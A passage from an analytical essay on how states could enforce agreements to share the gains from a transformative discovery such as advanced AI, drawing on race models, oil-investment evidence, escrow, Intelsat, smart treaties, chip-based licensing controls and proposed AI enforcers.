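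Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, analysed attacks and serious plans to attack between 1941 and 2000. They found that states were more likely to do either when they expected the other state to use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively, and that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not generally deter them. Fuhrmann reports, however, that the military costs helped dissuade the United States from attacking China and North Korea, and that Indian officials feared condemnation. Because the study groups serious plans with actual attacks, fear of the consequences might do little to stop governments from considering an attack but still stop many of them from carrying one out.

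Practical obstacles have mattered too. Iraq and Syria each had a single main facility that Israel could destroy in one raid. Fuhrmann thought Iran would be a much harder target because it had spread its programme over several sites. Israel and then the United States attacked the programme anyway in June 2025. Research that depends on widely shared knowledge, or on equipment in many ordinary buildings, would be even harder to stop by force.

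The threat of attack probably matters more than the small number of peacetime attacks suggests. If Debs and Monteiro are right, some states never start a programme because they expect a rival to destroy it, so no attack occurs. The record also covers only one kind of technology, and in nearly every case the attacker had little hope of benefiting from the programme it wanted to stop. A state with a credible claim to part of the gains would have more to lose by attacking.

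## Is it better to pay in money, access or technology?

A state that has lost its leverage over the discoverer can't easily recover it through cash payments, which make the state richer but give the discoverer little extra reason to keep paying. Technology might work better, because a state that keeps receiving it remains a potential rival.

Stafford and Trager (2022) explore this possibility in *The IAEA Solution*, using a model of two states racing to build advanced AI. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons. The paper is a preliminary draft, and some of its results come from numerical calculations instead of proofs.

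### A deal that keeps the gap constant

The leader has more AI advances than the laggard. In every period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1 and may produce one more advance. Research may also cause a failure, such as a serious accident, that hurts both states. The state with more advances can then give the other any number of its extra ones.

An advance brings in a fixed income every period. A state that has it alone gets all of that income, and two states that both have it get half each. Passing on an advance therefore moves half its value from the leader to the laggard without changing the total.

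Each new advance at the frontier also has a fixed chance of being transformative, and nobody knows beforehand which one will be. The first state to reach the transformative advance receives a benefit in every later period, while the other suffers a loss. Once it is reached, neither state has any more decisions to make.

Without a deal, the states may race until one of them makes the transformative discovery, or the laggard may give up once it falls too far behind. Under the deal, the laggard does no research, and each time the leader makes a new advance, it gives the laggard one older advance. The gap between them therefore stays the same until the leader makes the transformative discovery, which it keeps for itself. If the leader withholds an advance or the laggard does any research, the deal ends for good and the race restarts.

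The leader is then sure to win, and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer failures, because only one state tries out new technology and it shares only what it has already used.

### Why the gap can be too small or too large

As the gap between them widens, the laggard has more reason to accept this deal but the leader has less reason to honour it. Stafford and Trager plot an example with the following values.

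| Quantity | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Discount factor | 0.95 |
| Chance that a period of research produces an advance | 40% |
| Chance that a new frontier advance is transformative | 10% |
| Income from one advance, per period | 0.9 |
| Expected loss to each state from one state's failures, per period of research | 0.25 |
| Winner's benefit, per period | 1 |
| Loser's cost, per period | 4 |

Under the deal, the leader has a 4 percent chance each period of making the transformative discovery, so the deal lasts 25 periods on average.

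Without a deal, a laggard will keep doing research however far behind it is, even if it has no hope of winning. One more advance would bring it 0.45 a period from the next period onwards, which is worth 8.55 today. A period of research gives it a 40 percent chance of that advance, which is worth 3.42, and costs 1.25, including the laggard's own expected losses from failures.

A leader that far ahead cheats, because it gains 8.55 by withholding one advance and loses only about 6.4 from the race that follows. It loses that much because the laggard's research causes more failures and erodes the leader's exclusive advances slightly faster than the deal would have. When the laggard is closer, the leader also runs a real risk of losing the race. Winning is worth 5 more per period than losing, which amounts to 95 at the time of the discovery, so even a modest chance of being overtaken can outweigh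 the gain from cheating.

In this example, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two advances ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good enough chance of winning. With a gap of three or more, the leader prefers to stop sharing.

Lower stakes make agreement harder. If losing the race reduces a state's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard accepts the deal whatever the gap between them, but the leader never shares because it has too little to fear from a race. This is Stafford and Trager's most surprising result, since one would expect a bigger prize to make agreement harder.

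Whether the states can avoid a race also depends on the value of ordinary advances. If it is low, a large enough gap between leader and laggard always prevents a race, because either the laggard gives up by itself or the leader shares technology to avoid the failures that the laggard's research would cause. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. If ordinary advances are worth more, the states may be able to avoid a race only when the gap is in a middle range, which they call the Goldilocks effect. This requires that discoveries come fairly quickly, that each is unlikely to be the transformative one, and that the stakes are high. If ordinary advances are worth too much, no gap prevents a race.

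Real states would also have to decide how to measure the gap. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. For a leader that makes four advances a year, a six-month delay keeps the gap at two advances. If AI doubles the speed of research, the same delay produces a gap of four, which may be too wide for the leader to keep sharing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leader and a follower in AI, distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level from how long the leader could stop work and stay ahead. A follower that learns from the leader's discoveries can make the same advances faster, so a leader that was at the follower's level a year ago could lose its lead in much less than a year if it stopped work.

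### Why cash can fail where technology works

Stafford and Trager also consider a version in which the leader pays the laggard to stop research and keeps its technology to itself. Every discovery then widens the gap. As the laggard's chance of catching up shrinks, the leader is willing to pay less.

Suppose the laggard would abandon the race if it were ten advances behind. Once the gap reaches ten, the leader can stop paying without risking a race. A laggard that is nine behind knows the leader's next discovery will end its income, so it may prefer to resume research while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and sees no point in paying at a gap of nine. The same reasoning applies at eight, and so on back to the beginning, so the two never make the deal. A single large payment doesn't help, because the laggard could take the money and continue its research.

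The laggard's restraint is part of k, the value of its cooperation to the other side, and that restraint is worth less if the laggard becomes less able to race. A steady supply of technology preserves the laggard's ability to race, whereas cash lets it decline.

But cash deals don't always unravel. If discoveries are rare, a laggard one step from losing its payments can expect to collect them for a long time, so it may be content to wait. Stafford and Trager find that both kinds of deal work in some cases and only cash works in others. Cash also makes the peace more robust to surprises, because a laggard that has fallen far behind is less likely to rejoin the race whatever happens. Technology has the clearest advantage when ordinary advances come quickly but the transformative one is probably far off.

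The laggard's threat may be weaker in practice than in the model. In the model, a laggard can stop research for 20 periods and then resume at full strength, but a real state would lose scientists and experience. Stafford and Trager mention that a real agreement might allow the laggard to do related research well short of the forbidden technology. That would keep its scientists in practice, but it would also make cheating easier to hide.

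### If one side can't monitor the other

In an extension of the model, the laggard can do research secretly while still collecting the leader's advances. It can't profit from its own discoveries until it works in the open, and any failure gives it away. Sometimes the temptation to cheat is too great, so the leader refuses to share. In other cases the laggard complies even though nobody can inspect it, for example because the transformative discovery is far away or failures are likely or damaging. Some laggards would comply even if they were certain not to be caught, since they would rather have free technology than pay for a small chance of winning.

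In another extension, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so it can't demand one advance for each. The leader hands over an advance on a fixed schedule instead, and the gap between them can grow or shrink by chance. If the leader goes long enough without a discovery, the laggard catches up and the leader has nothing left to give. The laggard can't tell whether the leader is unlucky or cheating, so the deal ends. Any such deal could collapse by accident, but Stafford and Trager find that some are still self-enforcing. These deals require that the chance and value of an ordinary advance be in a middle range and that any given advance be unlikely to be transformative.

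Each extension assumes that one state can observe everything and the other nothing. Stafford and Trager do not examine the harder case in which two rivals each suspect the other of hiding work.

### Sharing on the way to the prize

The game ends when one state makes the transformative discovery. After that, the winner's gain and the loser's loss are fixed, the winner has no decision to make about sharing, and a threat to resume the race is worthless. In the plotted example, the laggard accepts the deal knowing that it will eventually lose 4 a period. Stafford and Trager therefore explain why a leader might share technology before the discovery, but not why it would share the gains from the discovery itself.

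A pact to divide the prize could even discourage the leader from sharing its ordinary advances during the race. A believable promise to compensate the loser lowers the stakes, and if they are low enough, the leader has no reason to share those advances. States that wanted both kinds of sharing might need some other way to keep the leader sharing during the race.

### What the recipient keeps

A discoverer could share the final prize in several ways. GovAI's 2025 report on sharing the benefits of AI distinguishes between sharing the resources used to develop AI, access to AI systems, and the financial proceeds. When no court can enforce the promise to share, it is useful to compare these options by what the recipient would still have if the discoverer broke it.

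| Form of payment | What the recipient keeps if payment stops | Effect on its leverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash | Whatever it has saved or invested | Little, unless it buys research or arms |
| Equity | Its shares, if the discoverer's government respects them | Little |
| Access to a service | Only what it has already made with the service | Negative, if it has come to depend on the service |
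| Know-how | Everything it has learned, though this goes out of date | Can resume research from a better starting point |
| Productive capacity | Working factories or data centres, if it can supply and staff them | Can meet more of its own needs and perhaps compete |

The recipient can spend cash on whatever it needs most, but the payer can easily stop sending it. GovAI notes that only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023. That target is a weaker commitment than a treaty payment would be, but the shortfall suggests that governments often fail to keep promises to send money abroad when breaking them has few consequences.

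A recipient paid in equity would own part of the companies that profit from the discovery. GovAI describes a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. The fund's income would rise with the companies' profits, so nobody would need to renegotiate the payment if the technology proved far more valuable than expected. However, the companies would probably be based in the discovering state, which could tax or seize the dividends.

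Access is the easiest form of payment to take back. *Structured access* (2022) describes an arrangement in which people use an AI system through the cloud without receiving a copy of the software. This makes the system harder to modify or misuse, but it also lets the provider cut users off. GovAI warns that a country which relied on such a system for its economy and public services would be vulnerable to threats from the provider. The payment would then give the discoverer leverage over the loser, rather than the reverse.

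Know-how and productive capacity last longer, although each may be worth little without the other. GovAI points out that computing power is of limited use without people who know how to use it, and that making advanced chips takes a great deal of money and existing expertise. Owning chips can also give the recipient less than full control, since the supplier might build in limits on their use.

The running example shows why lasting payments are valuable. Suppose the discoverer hands over factories and expertise that permanently shift 32.8 of its yearly income to the other state. This costs the discoverer as much as paying 32.8 in cash every year, so with k at 2 and δ at 0.9 it is just willing to do it. But it has to make that decision only once. If k later falls to 0.2, a discoverer that pays in cash will pay at most 3.6 a year, whereas a state that already has the factories will still earn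 32.8 a year. The risk for the discoverer is that the other state will accept the factories and then stop cooperating.

The forms of payment divide roughly into those that share only benefits and those that also share power. Cash or monitored access can make another country much better off without changing the balance of power. Handing over a frontier model, a chip industry or a veto over how the discoverer uses its technology would change that balance. The distinction isn't sharp, because a large enough payment can buy power too. The discoverer will generally prefer to share only benefits, but a rival that is giving up its own programme has good reason to demand some power, because otherwise it would have nothing to fall back on if the discoverer broke its promise.

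### What governments and researchers propose

Current proposals for AI mostly concern benefits. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on sharing the benefits of AI fairly (The National, *New global AI declaration*, 2026). At the same summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power (Anews, *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations*, 2026). In July, Guterres promised detailed recommendations for the fund and said that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a training and cooperation network (WAM, *Guterres*, 2026).

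China has paired its diplomacy with an offer of technology. An intergovernmental body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, began in Shanghai in July 2026. In an interview with the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *China, West need to cooperate on setting global AI governing standards*, the Oxford adviser Sam Daws said that developing countries could build on China's open-source AI to make systems suited to their own languages and needs. A country that has downloaded such a model can keep using it even if its relations with China worsen, though it may depend on China for the next version.

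Researchers have suggested broader packages. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution of money, transfer of technology and skills, and limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. A companion article, *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), recommends more specific measures, such as credits for computing power, openly available models, and patent pools like those that have widened access to medicines. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes controlled transfers of computing power, algorithms and data, along with funds run through the UN and development banks.

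Most of the intended recipients have no frontier AI programme to give up, so these proposals lack the main incentive in Stafford and Trager's model. In that model, the leader shares because the laggard might otherwise overtake it or cause accidents. A leading state has other reasons to help a poor country, such as winning allies and customers, but those reasons may not last.

For now, rivalry between the leading states may give smaller ones some bargaining power. Minnich (2025), in *Trump, U.S.-China competition, and the future of technology transfer*, argues that competition between the United States and China will probably give developing countries more opportunities to obtain technology. But Minnich also compares great powers to firms in a market with few sellers, which can compete or collude. If the two countries agreed to share a discovery, the pact might reduce their rivalry and so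 weaken their reasons to share technology with anyone else.

### When leverage spreads danger

Technology that protects the recipient against a broken promise can also be dangerous. Stafford and Trager largely set this problem aside by assuming that an advance the leader has already used safely causes no failures when the laggard adopts it. That assumption is plausible for accidents the leader has learned to prevent, but much less so for deliberate misuse, because a system that is harmless in its developer's hands could help someone else make a biological weapon.

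GovAI warns that once AI capabilities have spread widely, it can be practically impossible to restrict or recall them. This makes technology a secure form of payment, because the discoverer can't punish the recipient by taking it back. It also means the discoverer can't correct a mistake.

Sharing can also cause the race it is meant to prevent. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study when states use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard avoids the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A deal that keeps the gap constant should stop the laggard from catching up, but a leader that hands over more than it intended could help create a dangerous competitor. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that an agreement that suits the two states might not suit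 everyone else, and that a complete ban on research could be better for the most dangerous technologies.

Spreading AI more widely has safety benefits too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that models anyone can download are easier for outsiders to examine, and that they spread the ability to develop and govern AI beyond a few powerful countries and companies. It cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that these benefits may outweigh the additional risk. The balance probably depends on how capable the model is, and it could change as models improve.

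*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a US-led partnership to develop frontier AI, includes a possible compromise between sharing access and sharing technology. The partnership could either give users in other participating states direct access to its model, or transfer the model to a licensed organisation in each state, which would provide access locally. Monitors would check that the organisation didn't copy the model or retrain it in dangerous ways. If the partnership later broke its promises, a state with a licensed copy might still have a working system, unlike a state that relied on direct access. But the state with the copy would have little ability to build a better system, so it would keep some of the benefits without becoming much more able to threaten to re-enter the race.

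## Can early payment, collateral or a third party secure the promise?

A treaty can set the timing of payments as well as their size, and the timing affects whether the discoverer keeps paying. In Ray's model, the party that might renege gets its largest gains late. One example is a lender who makes a new loan every period to a borrower who can refuse to repay. If the lender has the stronger bargaining position, the loans start small and grow, and at first the borrower hands over everything it produces with them. Eventually the loans stop growing, the lender only breaks even, and the borrower keeps the whole surplus. A reward due in year five gives the borrower a reason to repay in every earlier year, which a reward already received in year one would not do.

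### Investing where the government can seize the output

Thomas and Worrall (1994), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, apply this idea to a company that invests in a foreign country. Each period the company decides how much to invest, the investment produces some output, and the host government either takes the agreed payment or confiscates everything. After a confiscation the company never invests there again. If t is the agreed payment, r(I) the output from an investment of I, and V the value to the government of the agreement from the next period on, the government keeps its word as long as

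t + δV ≥ r(I)

The government is more tempted to confiscate a larger investment, but less so if it expects to receive more from the company in the future. The company therefore starts with a small investment and promises the government more later. An earlier version of the paper, Thomas and Worrall (1990), proves that if the government is risk-neutral, investment never falls, and the government receives nothing until the period before investment reaches its peak.

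Suppose that an investment of I produces 2√I and that δ is 0.8. The most profitable investment is 1, which produces 2. The agreement that is best for the company then looks like this:

| Year | Investment | Output | Payment to the government | Company's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.28 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 1.31 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.64 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| 4 onwards | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

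In every year the government is indifferent between confiscating and waiting. In year 2, for example, it could seize 1.31. If it waits, the agreement will be worth 1.64 to it in year 3, which is equivalent to 1.31 in year 2. The company could invest the full amount from the start, but it would then have to pay the government 0.40 every year. Starting slowly instead raises the present value of the company's profits from 3.0 to 3.6 and cuts the agreement's value to the government from 2.0 to 1.05.

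### Paying most in the first years

The discoverer in a sharing pact is in the same position as the host government, so it should pay the most at the beginning and keep more of its income later.

This order also suits a discoverer that will gradually stop needing other states. Suppose that in the running example the other state's cooperation is worth 2 a year to the discoverer for the first five years after the discovery and only 0.2 a year after that. A treaty with constant annual payments could require at most 3.6 a year, because the discoverer would refuse to pay more once the cooperation was worth only 0.2. But a treaty with larger early payments could require 32.8 in each of the first four years and 3.6 a year afterwards. With δ at 0.9, the present value of the payments would be about 136, compared with 36 if they were constant.

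The discoverer could settle the debt with a single payment of about 93 in the first year. The other state would get less in total, but it would no longer have to worry about misjudging the later value of its cooperation. But few governments would give up 93 percent of the first year's new income.

A state could also pay before the discovery, while it still has a reason to sign. This only makes sense if one state is the clear favourite, because at even odds the two payments would cancel out. When the odds are 90 to 10, the leader in the running example will agree to pay about 12.3 a year if it wins. If the discovery is five years away, a single payment of about 65 today has the same expected value. The laggard would then have its money whatever the leader did later. But the leader would have paid even if it went on to lose the race, and it would still have to trust the laggard to pay its own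 share. The leader would therefore lose much of the insurance that made it want to sign.

### Evidence from oil fields

The oil industry offers the best evidence that real agreements follow the pattern in Thomas and Worrall's model. *I'll pay you later* (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2022) compares countries with strong and weak constraints on their governments, using 2,620 oil and gas sites in 49 countries where the seven largest multinational oil companies began production between 1974 and 1999. According to the researchers' summary, *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* (FREE Policy Briefs), sites in countries with weak constraints took about two years longer to reach two-thirds of their total production over 35 years. Investment and tax payments also came about two years later. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for each site's size, location,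 climate, fuel type and operator. They estimate that the delay reduced a site's value by about 8 percent.

Countries with weak institutions may also have poor roads and a lot of red tape, which could themselves delay projects. Paltseva and colleagues therefore looked at what happened when the risk of expropriation changed. Until the late 1960s, the United States, Britain and France were prepared to use force to protect their oil companies, and in 1953 American and British intelligence agencies backed a coup against an Iranian prime minister who had challenged a British oil company. After the late 1960s, the three countries intervened much less often, and expropriations rose. The delay was absent in the early 1960s, appeared between about 1968 and 1973, and lasted about five years just after the change. It was longest when a company was new to a country and disappeared after about 20 years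 of dealings, as the theory predicts.

The price of oil jumped in 1973 and 1974, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the loss of military protection caused the delay. In a later draft covering 7,450 fields and 144 companies, *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement* (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2026) compares American, British and French companies with companies from elsewhere, which had not had the same protection. In the strictest comparison, the first group's production slowed by about two years relative to that of the other companies, which had already been delaying production before the change. The equivalent estimate for the start of tax payments, 2.7 years, is too imprecise to rule out no delay.

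Host governments' share of the profits also rose by about 20 percentage points. That fits the idea that companies had to promise more, but governments that no longer feared an invasion could also have driven a harder bargain. The study's model does not clearly predict whether the yearly share should rise or fall. The data record when oil was produced and when companies paid tax, not what anyone had promised. They are good evidence that companies hold back when they can't rely on enforcement, but weaker evidence that late rewards kept governments from seizing the fields.

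A host government also had a reason to wait because it wanted the company's next investment. A discoverer may have no such reason. Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical companies spread their investments over several stages, although this was somewhat less efficient, so that they would have something new to offer when a government pressed them. A state that lost a technological race could likewise offer its most valuable cooperation in stages, if it had any that the discoverer still wanted.

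### Collateral

The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1983 that companies often support their contracts with the commercial equivalent of hostages, assets that a party will lose if it breaks its word. A hostage can secure a sharing pact only if the discoverer cannot take it back and, after the discovery, still values it more than the payments it has promised to make.

The biggest difficulty is the size of the deposit required. Suppose the discoverer owes 32.8 a year and needs nothing from the other state, so k is zero. It will keep paying only if it would otherwise lose a deposit that earns it at least 32.8 a year. At a return of 11 percent, the deposit would have to be about 295, or nearly three years of the discoverer's entire income from the technology. Both states would have to put up that much beforehand, since neither knows which will owe the payments.

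In a discussion of private deals, Forethought notes that escrow cannot hold wealth that doesn't exist yet. In its example of the United States and China, even if each side pledged all 10 units of its pre-race resources, the winner would forfeit only a thousandth of its new resources by reneging. Under Forethought's utility function, that loss would lower the winner's utility by 0.0004, whereas handing over half its resources would lower it by 0.30. The discoverer could add to the deposit once it was rich, but it would have to be willing to make each additional payment.

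Governments have used escrow for debts of a known size. *Smart treaties* (Lehmann 2025) gives two examples, with sums in 2024 dollars. Iran deposited $3.95 billion in 1981 as part of the Algiers Accords, its settlement with the United States after the hostage crisis. Libya deposited $4.6 billion with a Swiss bank in 2003 in return for an end to sanctions over the Lockerbie bombing. Both governments already had the money and wanted something the other side could still withhold.

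Williamson also warned that a hostage can tempt the party that holds it. If the other state can spend the deposit, it has a reason to falsely accuse the discoverer of a breach. An asset that only the discoverer can use, such as a laboratory with specialised equipment, avoids this temptation, but it wouldn't compensate the other state if the discoverer did stop paying.

Once the discoverer has lost its collateral, the other state can no longer threaten to take it. In 1963, for example, the United States suspended aid to Sri Lanka for nationalising the fuel distribution facilities of American oil companies. According to Thomas and Worrall, Sri Lanka then nationalised nearly all the other facilities of this kind, because it had no more aid to lose. Collateral is therefore more useful if the other state can take part of it for each missed payment.

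The two states might buy large shareholdings in each other's companies, but the discoverer's government could then seize most of the value. The loser's shares in the discoverer's companies might be very valuable. The loser could seize the discoverer's shares in its own companies in return, but these might be worth little if the new technology had put those companies out of business.

### Joint ownership and Intelsat

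States can also own the technology together from the start, as the members of Intelsat did with the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat was not a pact between states unsure who would win, because the United States was already well ahead when it and ten other countries signed an interim agreement in 1964 to own the satellites jointly. An American company, Comsat, managed the system and held 61 percent of it, a share that could fall only to 50.6 percent as new members joined. Important decisions needed Comsat's votes plus at least another 12.5 percent, so Comsat could block any of them but needed some support to pass one.

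A second Intelsat agreement, signed in 1971, tied each member's share to how much it used the system and limited any one member to 40 percent of the votes. As other countries used the satellites more, the American share fell to about a fifth by the late 1990s. More than 140 countries had joined by 2001, when the members turned Intelsat into a private company.

The United States had a good reason to keep sharing that had little to do with the shareholdings. An international call needs a ground station at each end, and in most countries a state telephone monopoly controlled the station. The United States could launch a satellite by itself, but it couldn't connect a call to France without France's help. In the running example's terms, k was large, and the technology didn't reduce it.

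The United States also had strong leverage over the other members. In the early 1970s Western European countries still depended on American rockets to launch communications satellites. The United States agreed to launch the Franco-German Symphonie satellites only if their owners did not use them commercially, which gave Europe another reason to develop its own Ariane rocket. The treaty also did not restrain the United States once its interests changed. It required members to consult Intelsat before using a competing international system, but Intelsat could only make recommendations. In 1984 President Reagan declared that competing American systems were in the national interest, and the first privately owned one had a satellite in orbit by 1988.

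A state that discovered a new energy source or built a powerful AI system could use it at home without a foreign partner. Joint ownership would restrain it only if the technology couldn't run without both states, for example because each made an essential part. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that no single state has the full supply chain for the most advanced chips, and suggest that states could deliberately keep it that way. The restraint would last until the discoverer learned to make the other state's parts, and the discovery might help it do so.

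### Courts, arbitrators and smart contracts

An enforcer is useful only if the discoverer can't disable it after the discovery. The easiest enforcer to set up is the discoverer's own legal system. Before the race is over, each state could write its obligation into its constitution and allow the other to sue in its courts. The oil evidence suggests that domestic limits on a government make its promises more believable, since companies delayed less where those limits were strong. But governments with strong institutions also change a deal's terms when enough money is at stake. Thomas and Worrall mention that Britain raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil in several steps, from 45 percent in 1978 to 75 percent in 1982. After a discovery, voters would probably ask why so much of the income was going abroad, and a legislature with a large enough majority could repeal the obligation.

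The discoverer's legislature can't overrule an international arbitrator, but its government can refuse to pay. Thomas and Worrall note that decisions of the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes are legally binding, but the Centre can't make a host country pay more than it is willing to. The winning party can ask courts in other countries to seize the losing state's commercial property there, so an award can be enforced when that state has valuable property abroad. Paltseva and colleagues end their main comparison in 1980 because arbitration grew after that and could have reduced companies' need to delay. For a pact to share a discovery, arbitration has the same weakness as collateral, since the discoverer's property abroad may be worth much less than what it owes.

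Some scholars have proposed smart treaties, which would enforce payment automatically through a smart contract, a program that releases money when certain conditions are met. The program runs on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain. Lehmann compares the program to a ticket machine, which can only give out money that somebody has already put in. A smart treaty is therefore a form of escrow, and it can't collect income from a discovery that nobody has made yet.

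The program also has no access to information from outside the blockchain, so a person, an institution or an electronic sensor has to report whether a state has broken the treaty. Enforcement is no longer automatic if it depends on a person or an institution, and a sensor requires the states to trust whoever has access to it. Lehmann adds that the money has to be in cryptocurrency, whose value could collapse and leave too little at stake, and that a thief who stole the arbitrator's digital key could send the money to either side.

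One advantage of smart treaties over ordinary escrow is that they put the money outside any country's jurisdiction. But the people who run the network can still override the program. In 2016, after a thief took $50 million from a faulty smart contract on Ethereum, the blockchain's users rewrote its record to undo the theft. On some blockchains, including Bitcoin's, anyone with more than half of the network's computing power can also rewrite recent transactions. This risk is greater if the discovery is in computing, since the discoverer might be the only state able to do this.

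### Chips that enforce the terms

Aarne and Petrie's proposal for AI would build enforcement into the technology. Each advanced AI chip would carry a secure processor that could prove what the chip had been used for or stop it from breaking agreed rules. The participating states could change the rules only by signing an update together. Each set of rules would expire after a fixed time, perhaps three months, and chips that had not received a new set would lock down.

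Controls on computing power and AI models could restore some of the leverage a losing state would otherwise lack. For example, each group of states could be able to disable much of the others' computing power by refusing to renew its licence. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to do this often, but they think the possibility would help lagging states persuade the leader to slow down or share its technology. They also consider a rule that would stop a developer from using a new AI model until it had shared the model with certain other states, but they say this would be hard to enforce without a trusted third party to hold the model in escrow. Neither arrangement can collect a cash payment, though a state that can shut down the discoverer's chips could threaten to do so unless it is paid.

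A leader also has to want to join. Aarne and Petrie give the agreement a value of 1 to each state and give both losing the race and a catastrophe a value of 0. If winning is worth W, the race has a probability c of ending in catastrophe, and the leader would otherwise win with probability p, the leader joins when

W × (1 − c) × p < 1

They suggest that W, the value of winning, might be 1.5 and c, the risk of catastrophe, might be at least 0.1, and say that a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning might still join for plausible values. But if W is 1.5 and c is 0.1, the leader would not join, because racing would be worth 1.08 to it and the agreement only 1. It would join only if the risk of catastrophe were at least about 17 percent, or if the laggard offered concessions that made the agreement worth at least 8 percent more to the leader.

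| Leader's chance of winning, without a catastrophe | Catastrophe risk above which it joins, if winning is worth 1.5 | Catastrophe risk above which it joins, if winning is worth 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | joins at any risk | above 0% |
| 70% | 5% | 29% |
| 80% | 17% | 38% |
| 90% | 26% | 44% |

In this calculation, a state prefers the agreement mainly because racing is dangerous. A state that has already won the race safely no longer faces that danger, so it prefers the 1.5 it gets by leaving to the 1 it gets by staying. From then on, the agreement depends on whether that state can leave.

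A state might escape the chips' controls by finding a flaw in their secure processors or by making chips without such processors. Aarne and Petrie expect making new chips to be slow enough for other states to react, but they worry that a software flaw could free a very large number of chips at once. The other states, still obeying the old rules, could then fall behind quickly. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement would probably be more stable if chips only reported violations instead of blocking them, because if one state cheated, the others could immediately stop complying too. That would help while the race was still close, but it would do little against a discoverer that had already won.

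### AI systems as enforcers

Forethought considers several ways AI systems could enforce a deal. For example, a state could let an AI system decide when to retaliate, and design it to do so even when retaliation was no longer in the state's interest. This resembles the "Dead Hand", a Soviet system for launching a nuclear counterattack after an enemy strike, except that an AI system could respond to a small breach with a small punishment. Delegating the decision would make threats by the state without the technology more believable. It could not make them more damaging, so it would not help if the discovery had left that state unable to retaliate.

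A state could instead give an AI system the means to damage the state's own resources if the state broke the deal. Such a system would not depend on the other state's strength. But it would be inside the discoverer's territory, where the discoverer's engineers could try to disable it, and Forethought accepts that the other state might struggle to check what the system would do. If the discovery is a more advanced AI, the discoverer would also have the best tools for defeating the older one.

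Forethought's most ambitious suggestion is an impartial military force that the United States and China would build together and AI systems would control. In the past, any force strong enough to police the great powers would have been the first thing each of them tried to capture. Forethought argues that AI controllers could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify because both sides would have helped design them. But a force with today's weapons might be too weak to restrain a state with a decisive advantage, so it would need access to the new technology as soon as the discoverer had it.

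If only very advanced AI can run such an enforcer, the states may also be unable to build it until one of them has made the discovery. That state would then have no reason to help.

States could also merge some of their functions, as European Union members have done with trade policy and, in many cases, their currency. This would raise k because a state would lose more by breaking away, and it requires no new technology. Britain's departure from the EU in 2020 shows that a country can still leave when it thinks leaving is worth the losses. Forethought is unsure whether any combination of these methods would hold a major power to its promise, though it is more hopeful than not.

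### Agreements that expire

States that can't secure a permanent promise might settle for a shorter one. Forethought suggests that a first agreement could cover only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years and commit the states to negotiate about the rest near the end of that period.

A known end date makes the last payment harder to secure. Thomas and Worrall observe that if their model had a final period, the government would certainly confiscate the output in that period, and the company would expect this and not invest. A discoverer would likewise skip its last payment if doing so had no consequences. The other state would then have no reason to reward the payment before it, and the whole agreement could unravel. The other state must therefore be able to punish the discoverer after the treaty ends. In the running example, with k at 2, it can secure a final payment of 32.8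 by threatening to suspend cooperation for one year after the treaty expires.

An approaching expiry date might also set off a race between the states, which could be expensive. Suppose a treaty splits an income of 100 a year equally until it expires, after which the stronger state takes everything. With δ at 0.9, the income from then on is worth 1,000 at expiry. If the states compete for it as in the simple contest, each will spend a quarter of that, or 250, trying to become the stronger one. The present value of each state's spending at the start of the treaty is 87 if the treaty lasts ten years and 30 if it lasts 20, so a longer term reduces the burden but doesn't prevent the race. Guaranteeing the weaker state a quarter of the income after expiry would halve the spending, as long as both states believed the guarantee.

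States could avoid a single deadline by extending the treaty every year, so that ten years always remained unless one of them gave notice. A state that wanted to leave would then have to announce it ten years ahead or openly break the treaty. The warning would be valuable mainly to a rival that could still catch up or find new allies.

If the states fail to renew an ordinary treaty, the discoverer is free to keep everything, so it can simply wait. Under Aarne and Petrie's rules for AI chips, a failure to renew would lock down everyone's chips, which would give the discoverer a reason to negotiate. But a state that had secretly learned to run its chips without permission could refuse to sign and shut down its rivals' computers. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the participating states extend the old rules. With only two states, requiring both signatures would let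 either state shut down the other's chips, while requiring only one would leave neither with a veto.

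## What if progress and profits can be hidden?

The running example assumes that everyone can see which state has made the discovery and how much the discovery earns. Real states can hide how close they are to the discovery, whether they have made it, and how much they gain from it. Hiding progress affects which states sign the agreement, hiding the discovery delays the payments, and hiding profits reduces the payments.

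### Secret progress before signing

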